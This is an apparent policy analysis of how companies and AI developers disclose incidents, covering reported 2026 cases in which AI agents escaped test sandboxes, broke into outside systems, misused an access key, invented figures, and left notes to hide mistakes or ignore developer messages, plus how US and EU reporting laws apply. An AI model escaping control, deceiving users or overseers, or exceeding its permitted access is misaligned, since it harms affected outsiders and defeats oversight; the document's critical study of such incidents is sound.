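After the investigation, the FDA responded to the reports by moving surgical staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory class. The database can't show whether injuries fell, because it has no reliable count of devices in use, and the 2019 release made long-term trends even harder to read.

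### Which cyberattacks do companies disclose?

Companies often have a good chance of keeping a cyberattack quiet. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) looks for signs that US companies do this. It compares attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed.

Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month when a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed one. The researchers infer that managers disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones, as Dye's model predicts. They also estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has occurred.

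There are other ways to explain the gap. Investors may have punished the companies for hiding the attack, as well as for the attack itself. Journalists and security researchers are also more likely to discover a large attack than a small one. If companies hide attacks of every size and only the large ones are discovered, the withheld attacks in the study will be worse than the average withheld attack. The study is therefore better evidence that companies hide some serious attacks than that most of the attacks they hide are serious.

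State laws provide more useful evidence on whether reporting reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care when they knew they would have to report a breach.

Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

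Complaints are an imperfect measure, since most victims of identity theft probably never file one. But because complaints come from victims, a company can't lower their number by reporting less, which makes the result stronger than anything from aviation. The scheme was designed to hold companies to account and gives them none of the immunity that pilots get. The threat of having to report may prevent some failures even if people learn little from the reports.

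### Hospitals that admit their errors

Hospital lawyers traditionally advised doctors to say as little as possible after a mistake. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began to do the opposite. It investigates when a patient may have been harmed, tells the patient what it finds, and offers compensation if the care was at fault. If it concludes that the care was reasonable, it explains why and defends itself in court if necessary.

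Kachalia and colleagues (2010) examined the hospital's records from 1995 to 2007 in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*.

| | Before | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits or stays, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to settle a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

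The average monthly cost of liability fell by about 59%. On these figures, the hospital's lawyers had been wrong about what disclosure would cost, at least in Michigan. The loss from disclosing, which is the left side of the inequality, may have been zero or less for this hospital.

The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The health system also employs its own doctors and owns its insurer. A hospital whose surgeons are independent and insured by different companies would find it harder to agree on an apology and a payment.

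Later studies reported less dramatic results. Lambert and colleagues (2016) reported that a similar programme at the University of Illinois halved claims and nearly doubled incident reports from staff. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) provide a better test because they compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted such a programme with hospitals that hadn't. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and most other measures didn't change significantly. Liability didn't get worse at any of them.

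A hospital considering such a programme can therefore be fairly confident that disclosing errors won't ruin it financially, but it shouldn't count on saving 59%. The Michigan study measured claims and costs, so it doesn't show whether patients are safer. A hospital could halve its lawsuits by treating injured patients decently, even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

### Copying a scheme to another industry

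The US rail regulator tried to copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with its Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which also uses NASA to collect reports. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined by 2022, and that some left because they thought it was ineffective.

Pilots can report to NASA's ASRS without their airline's approval, whereas the rail scheme covers only workers whose employer has signed up. A railroad with a lot to hide can therefore stay out. Unions and industry groups also helped shape ASRS from the beginning, which is partly why their members trusted it.

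*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a reporting system for harm that AI models cause after release, and several governments now require some reports by law. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information, their staff have almost no unions, and AI can cause harm in any industry. If a regulator cooperated as closely with a few AI companies as the FAA does with the airlines, this might also look like regulatory capture.

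Aviation's protections also address the fear of punishment more than the fear of financial loss. Hudson's *Drawing the Line* lists several reasons why people in aviation keep quiet, such as looking unprofessional, risking prosecution, and bringing news that people in authority don't want to hear. Immunity helps mainly with prosecution and discipline. A pilot who reports that she misheard an altitude puts no aircraft order at risk, so once she is safe from punishment she has little left to lose. An engineer at a company about to go public may own shares in it, and a promise not to punish her won't compensate her if their price falls.

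## What have AI developers disclosed, and how late?

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, reported its worst accident to regulators within a day but later paid a criminal fine for leaving out part of what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

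The next day, Cruise staff played a video of the crash to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued the permit for its driverless cars. The department later said the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, but Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had probably tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection, but hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and didn't find that staff had meant to deceive them.

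Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging, which a bad connection can't explain. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise later paid $112,500 to a second state regulator and $1.5 million to the federal one. In November 2024, it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000. These sums were small for a business that had cost General Motors more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did the business far more harm, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis a month after the criminal settlement.

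### Separate clocks for the incidents of 2026

People at Cruise knew the worst part of the incident within hours, so the dispute was about what they did with that information. In 2026, AI developers often took weeks to notice what their models had done. A single figure for how late they disclosed incidents would therefore combine slow detection with slow disclosure. The time from event to detection shows how well a developer monitors its systems. Concealment can begin only after detection, unless managers chose not to look.

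| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to telling those affected | Detection to public disclosure | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8 days (11 to 19 July) | 1 to 2 days | 2 days | Hugging Face |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June to August | About a month (10 September) | Public by 23 September | — |
| OpenAI agents fill a dormant German wiki with posts | Spring to summer | — | Weeks | Outside researchers and Reuters |
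| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during a test | May to about July | — | Nearly two months | Google, after a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic's Claude models enter three organisations' systems | About three months for the earliest | — | Probably 9 days or less (30 July) | Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 72 days (from 18 July) | Days | Under two weeks | Anthropic |
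| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | Filed in May and August | — | Disclosed in October | Anthropic |

Several of these figures are approximate, and a dash marks a missing date. Nearly all the detection dates come from the developers, and a later detection date makes them look better because it shortens the apparent delay before disclosure.

### Two companies investigate the same break-in

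Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend. The company had told law enforcement, and it didn't know whose model was responsible. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff ran a freely available model on the company's own computers.

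The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and had meant to keep them in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates this contact to 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI followed up a security alert and found strange activity on its own systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

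Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal count of roughly ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation. By OpenAI's dates, about eight of those days passed before the alert, so detection appears to have been slow and disclosure fast.

However, some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage, and the security team opened an incident. The leaders handling it didn't know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. They fixed the problems they had found, and the tests resumed a few days before the break-in.

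When the team saw agents cross a limit in May, the attack on Hugging Face hadn't happened yet. Counting from late May would therefore overstate how long OpenAI took to disclose the break-in. Late May is a fair starting point for the earlier control failure, which the public learned about at least eight weeks after someone at OpenAI had seen it. The information seems to have stopped partway up the organisation, as news of the late valve did in the rocket company.

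OpenAI's first public statement was short and, as The Record pointed out, didn't specify what data the agents had accessed or how long they had been inside before anyone noticed. On 26 August, OpenAI published a fuller report of 37 pages, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages of their own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

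That week covers the attack and was a reasonable choice for a study of how the agents behaved. It leaves out the sighting in May and the days from 13 to 19 July, when agents were moving through OpenAI's own network unnoticed. The outside review therefore couldn't check when OpenAI first knew enough to act, and the answer still depends mainly on the company's own account.

State attorneys general have asked OpenAI directly about its discovery of the intrusion. Their letter of 4 August, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), covers all material on the company's "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion, along with material on its internal reviews and public statements. The European Commission's AI Office also wanted more than OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that it asked both developers for detailed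 information about their incidents.

### Waiting for the investigation to finish

An AI agent breached the Medicare portal in June, and OpenAI knew about it in August. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, write that OpenAI then waited a month to tell the Australian government. It emailed a general public inbox on 10 September. That might technically count as telling the affected party, but nobody who wanted a quick answer would report a breach that way.

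OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. The managers in the valve example gave the same reason for saying nothing before the minister's decision. Investigations take time and early accounts may turn out to be wrong, but Australian officials didn't need to know why the agent had entered their portal in order to check what it had touched.

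Google's delay is harder to measure. Gemini broke into three companies in May while an outside laboratory was running a test, and Google confirmed this in September. Fischer and Presta count nearly two months of silence, which ended only when the Wall Street Journal asked Google for comment. If they count from when Google learned of the break-ins, it found out only around July, perhaps because the laboratory was slow to notice them or report them. That would explain the delay until July, but not Google's silence from then until September.

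Agents had written thousands of posts on DSEwiki, an old German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had decided that the episode didn't need a separate announcement. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages and published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed its role the next day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number of posts at about 17,000, while The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* puts it at about 18,000.

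Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that its legal team hadn't discouraged an investigation, which doesn't settle whether anyone discouraged disclosure. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company also said that the wiki activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

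OpenAI's choice of label determined how quickly the public would hear about each event. It handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, for which it had an established notification procedure. It handled the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended, and it had no timetable for publishing such cases. Breaking into a company's servers is different from filling a forgotten wiki with messages, but the wiki also belonged to somebody else, and its owner could reasonably have expected to be notified whatever OpenAI called the event.

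The Business Times adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems because someone had misconfigured the test environment. The earliest case dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency, and Anthropic published the results on 30 July.

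If OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted the review, Anthropic took at most nine days to find and disclose the cases. Nobody outside the company seems to have connected Claude with the breaches before it disclosed them, so this is a better example of voluntary disclosure than OpenAI's. The review also shows that Anthropic could have found the earliest case months sooner by reading records it already had. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the summer's incidents, counts four such cases at Anthropic because the company later disclosed another.

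In October, Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and the visa applications along with several other unintended actions. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government. The Philadelphia police had a point in counting the weeks when the tip went undetected as part of the delay. A false tip can waste detectives' time or harm an innocent person whether or not the sender knows about it, so for the people affected, the delay starts when the tip is sent.

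The White House also reacted to these disclosures. Its Super Intelligence Force, set up that month to oversee advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. Developers can't disclose an incident until they detect it, so even with full compliance, the police would have learned the news only about a week sooner.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened. In the Anthropic cases with known dates, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incident. Better monitoring could have shortened those delays by months, while faster disclosure rules would have shortened them by only days.

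### OpenAI's September framework

On 16 September, twelve days after the wiki report, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework covers events that may fall short of a security breach, and OpenAI released six previously unreported examples with it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how the framework works.

Any employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

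- "ready for disclosure", which OpenAI says it will publish within six business days;
- "minor investigation", with a limit of 12 business days;
- "larger investigation", generally for complex cases that involve third parties.

The last track of OpenAI's framework has no fixed deadline, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and other obligations can delay the details. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them.

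The six examples show how slow disclosure was under the old practice. The table covers four of them. Its discovery dates come from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and its event dates come from the Indian Express and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

| What the model did | When it happened | When OpenAI found it | Days from discovery to publication |
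|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 114 |
| Used someone else's access key without permission, then invented the figures it couldn't find | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 114 |
| Left notes telling its later self to hide mistakes from users | During training | 9 July 2026 | 69 |
| Left notes telling its later self to ignore the developer's messages | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 38 |

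In other examples, agents in separate training runs exchanged messages, and agents working on a shared spreadsheet put it on a public website despite instructions to use only local files. Most of these incidents are minor, but even the fastest of the four disclosures in the table took OpenAI more than twice its new 12-day limit.

OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company had often waited until it could collect several cases into one report, or had added them to a new model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. This is a convenient way to publish research, but a reader who learns about a problem from the system card does so after the company has decided to release the model.

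The new deadlines should fix much of this for simple cases. They won't help with an event that nobody has noticed, such as the file upload that took OpenAI about seven months to find. They also set no limit for most cases that affect outsiders, who have the strongest claim to hear quickly. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slowest track, although it announced the break-in two days after the alert. It would be a pity if the framework slowed such announcements. A separate deadline for telling the affected party, before the public, would deal with the problem.

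The right of appeal also has a weakness, because OpenAI employees who want to publish a case have to persuade senior leaders, whose company may be harmed by the disclosure. If Reuters is right, those leaders already knew about the wiki and said nothing. In aviation reporting, by contrast, NASA's role was to keep reports away from the agency that could punish pilots.

OpenAI says the six cases aren't a complete account and don't cover the full range or severity of what the framework includes. It also warns against using them to judge how common misalignment is. It did, however, publish rates for one behaviour. According to Mediafax, monitors found notes about hiding mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% of those from its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can learn more from such rates than from a single odd example, though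 the rates depend on what the monitors can recognise.

Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because the company hadn't had enough security controls to catch them and its models had improved faster than it expected. He also said the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. That is largely true of misalignment that harms nobody, but a European code that OpenAI had signed already set deadlines for reporting some serious events.

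### Did a coming decision cause any of the delays?

OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep quiet in August, because it was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September. By then OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and, if Reuters is right, about the wiki. It had also known since 9 August that a model from the Astra family had left itself notes to ignore developers, but it did not publish this until 13 days after the rollout began. Customers would probably have wanted to know all of this before deciding whether to rely on Astra. OpenAI also hoped to sell shares to the public, although by mid-September Financial Express was describing the offering as delayed.

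The dates show that OpenAI had an incentive to wait, but not that the incentive influenced anyone. Large developers release models so often that a delay of a month or two in disclosure will usually overlap with preparations for the next release. OpenAI's stated reasons could also explain the dates. Its staff were investigating a major break-in that summer and may have put the wiki and Medicare cases aside.

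A diary in the Windscale case and internal messages in the 737 MAX case showed that people had thought about the coming decision. The closest equivalent for 2026 is Reuters' report about the wiki, but it describes leaders who were busy with the Hugging Face fallout, not protecting a product launch. The material the attorneys general listed could show more if it includes messages people sent each other in August.

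OpenAI named itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack while Astra was still on the way, despite an apparent incentive to stay silent. But Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The chance of exposure in the inequality for when concealment is worthwhile was therefore close to 1, and silence would have gained OpenAI a few days at most. OpenAI was right to make the announcement, but it is little evidence of what the company does when outsiders are unlikely to find out.

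OpenAI's less famous disclosures are more informative. Outsiders might never have heard of most of the six September cases if OpenAI hadn't disclosed them. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger Zvi, also quotes a July statement in which OpenAI volunteered that an internal model had misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured. Its August report on Hugging Face revealed the missed sighting in May, which made the company look worse. A company determined to hide everything embarrassing wouldn't have published these. They don't rule out selective silence, since a company can release minor cases and hold back the few that would affect a decision.

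The simple explanation that a company conceals failures to protect a share offering does not fit Anthropic well. The company disclosed the police tip and the visa applications by about 9 October and, judging by a news photograph, filed publicly for its offering around 27 October. A company trying to delay disclosure until after the filing would have waited longer. The offering may even have encouraged disclosure, because US securities law makes a company liable if its offering documents leave out facts that investors need. It would have been much riskier for Anthropic to omit from its prospectus an incident its staff knew about in September than to disclose it a few weeks earlier.

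## What must AI developers report by law?

OpenAI notified the European authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In California, where OpenAI is based, officials said the breach fell below the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. Whether a charge of concealment is justified depends on whether someone was entitled to know about the incident. For most AI incidents, that depends on how a few recent laws define the events they cover.

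The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. A developer that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has extra duties. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, at 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU rules, can grant a waiver.

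| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
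| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | A new state office | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | — |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
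| EU code of practice, voluntary | Companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Serious incidents | The national regulator where the incident happened | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Set by national law |
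| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Companies with shares listed in the US | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | The public, through an SEC filing | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Ordinary securities penalties |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to few systems so far, because the EU has postponed its main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

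In California, a small developer has to report but faces no fine if it doesn't. The passage of SB 53 that Kodama and Chen quote sets penalties only for large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very large model and ignore the reporting duty without risking the $1 million fine.

California's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and the SEC's from the day a company decides it is material. Even if Anthropic's false police tip had been reportable in California, the 72 days before the company noticed it wouldn't have counted towards the deadline. Starting from discovery is reasonable, but it gives developers no reason to look harder for incidents.

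Other parts of SB 53 may push developers to look for incidents. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and they risk the same $1 million fine if they don't follow it. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A developer that promised close monitoring in its framework would risk a fine for skipping it, though developers choose what to promise.

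### The Hugging Face breach under California's definition

California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a critical safety incident. An event qualifies if it fits any one of four descriptions:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) without permission, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
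- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A few days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied this definition to the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that none of the first three descriptions fits, because each requires actual harm.

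Hugging Face stores many models, so an intruder might well find weights there. But even stealing a frontier model's weights would count under the first description only if it led to death or injury.

For the second, the harm must be catastrophic, which the law defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion and replace credentials, which is expensive but far below that threshold.

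The third description comes closest to what happened. Most people would call the agents' escape from their sandbox a loss of control, but nobody was hurt, so the law doesn't require a report.

Arnold and Llerena found the remaining possibility, deception, doubtful at almost every step. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to get the answers to the test it had set them. They may have been deceiving their developer, or they may have been using every available means to complete the task. The answer could depend on whether they tried to hide what they were doing, which the public didn't know in July.

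The exception for tests seems less of an obstacle. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI hadn't planned for an attack on a real company and wasn't trying to elicit deception.

The last condition, that the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that hacking ability increases the damage an AI system could do, but so do most improvements in AI. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which they think is far from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

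A lawyer could argue instead that the breach was a small example of what the legislators feared, because SB 53's list of catastrophic risks includes autonomous cyberattacks and AI systems that evade their developers' control, and the agents did both. But the law defines a catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm as well as the type of behaviour, and the breach is evidence only about the behaviour. A developer could also say that the breach didn't increase its estimate of the risk because it already knew its model could do this, though that argument would work best for the developers with the most dangerous models.

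The California officials' view holds in practice for now, although no court has tested it. The 72-hour deadlines in New York's and Illinois's laws wouldn't have changed the outcome, because neither law was in force and both use essentially the same definition.

The definition also depends on conclusions that a developer often needs a long investigation to reach, such as whether a model deceived it or has become more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, but under these laws the duty to report begins only once the developer has it. In the meantime, the developer decides whether the event qualifies.

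California might have learned very little even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. They also list what an outsider would want to know, including how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI later acknowledged that a team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in May. A developer could leave out a detail like that and still meet the reporting requirements.

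### California considers a wider definition

SB 53 is narrower than an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called this a mistake.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November. The order, as quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), includes the question of how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hacks. The recommendations could lead to a special session of the legislature. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described the definition as narrow and wrote that no breakout had clearly met it.

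OpenAI also wants California to amend the law to require monitoring for "potential serious incidents" while models are being trained and tested. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company used the term to mean conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

The Hugging Face breach would easily fit that description. OpenAI's other incident of the summer, in which its agents left thousands of posts on a German wiki, probably wouldn't, because a public wiki holds little confidential information. Anthropic's visa applications wouldn't either, if the State Department is right that nobody breached its systems. The quoted passage also calls for monitoring but doesn't specify who should receive the results. It would still be a real improvement on a law that applies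 only after someone is hurt.

GovAI recommends going further by requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that their models cause during training, testing and internal use. That would cover nearly everything developers disclosed in 2026. Regulators would receive far more reports, many of them of little interest.

### The same breach under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The first is death or serious harm to a person's health, and nothing suggests that the Hugging Face breach caused either.

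The second is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, but the attack reached only part of its systems and the company recovered.

The third kind of harm is an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is one of those rights, so this category could matter if the agents reached personal information about European users. A lawyer would still have to show that someone broke a legal obligation, since a company can suffer a break-in without violating data protection law.

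The fourth is serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face had costs, and damage to servers and data is arguably damage to property. The Act doesn't give a figure for "serious", and a cautious developer would probably want one before deciding not to report.

On the wording alone, the breach is a borderline case. Fischer and Presta think that the definition arguably doesn't cover it. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. Both positions can make sense because the four harms depend on what an AI system damages. Agents could get just as far out of control next time without damaging anything on the list.

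The strongest support for reporting comes from outside the Act's definition. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, although Fischer and Presta point out that it isn't binding. The code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance with the Act, also includes serious cybersecurity breaches and gives them five days to report one. OpenAI, a signatory, linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so if the deadline ran from then, its first report was due by 25 July.

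The code also asks for much more than the state laws do. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures.

### Does the Act reach models under test?

Lawyers cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, say that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the four harms are irrelevant.

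The text of the EU AI Act gives some support to the view that a developer's duties begin only when it releases a model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they go on the market, and Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development on AI models before their release. Under that reading, an unreleased model can't cause a reportable incident.

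But the exemption may not cover the whole test. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one, and Arnold and Llerena describe only the second as unreleased. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time, OpenAI couldn't easily call it a prototype. It would have to argue that switching off Sol's usual safeguards for the test made it a prototype again, which seems hard to defend.

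Under Article 2(8), the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". In the Act, that phrase means trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory. OpenAI meant to keep this test inside, so the exception may not apply even though the agents reached real systems. The Act would then cover a planned trial on real systems but not an accidental attack on them, which would be odd but possible.

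The purpose of Article 55 also counts against a broad exemption. The article requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, and much of that work has to happen before release. The exemption presumably exists so that researchers can experiment without paperwork for every prototype, and its drafters probably did not consider prototypes that break into other companies' systems.

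The Commission doesn't seem to have answered the objection in public, but its questions to developers imply that it thinks the Act covers testing. According to Constantin, the AI Office asked about security in its first requests to developers, including whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of. The Commission would have little reason to ask this if it thought otherwise. A court may eventually have to decide, and developers have a reason to keep the question open until then.

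### What the AI Office has done

Accounts of the AI Office's response differ. Fischer and Presta write that it opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Constantin cites Euronews as reporting that the Commission is "investigating" both OpenAI and Anthropic. In a speech on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said only that the AI Office had "sent Requests for Information".

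According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the AI Office issued its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. One set covered safety and security, including outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright and was unrelated to the summer's incidents.

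The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the safety requests. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, though The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, hadn't independently verified this.

Requests for information are legally binding and are a preliminary step before formal proceedings. A developer that ignores one, or gives a false or incomplete answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the answers don't satisfy the AI Office, it can evaluate a model itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. None of the accounts from October or November describes the AI Office taking these further steps against OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents.

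The AI Office is making inquiries under its legal powers. In everyday language it is fair to call this an "investigation", but readers could take the word to mean that the Commission has formally accused someone of breaking the law, which it doesn't appear to have done.

The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI discovered the breach. The duty to report serious incidents already existed, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaking it. The Commission can still request information about July, though its requests may be more useful for finding out how OpenAI tests its models now than for penalising it over how it reported the breach.

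### When investors have a right to know

No US federal law deals specifically with AI incidents, according to a September 2026 explainer by CNA. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to tell anyone if the behaviour causes no data breach, harm to consumers or loss to investors.

The SEC's rule on cyber incidents applies to all listed companies, including AI developers. Once a company decides that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important, it has four business days to disclose the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, but the SEC doesn't set a number of days for that decision.

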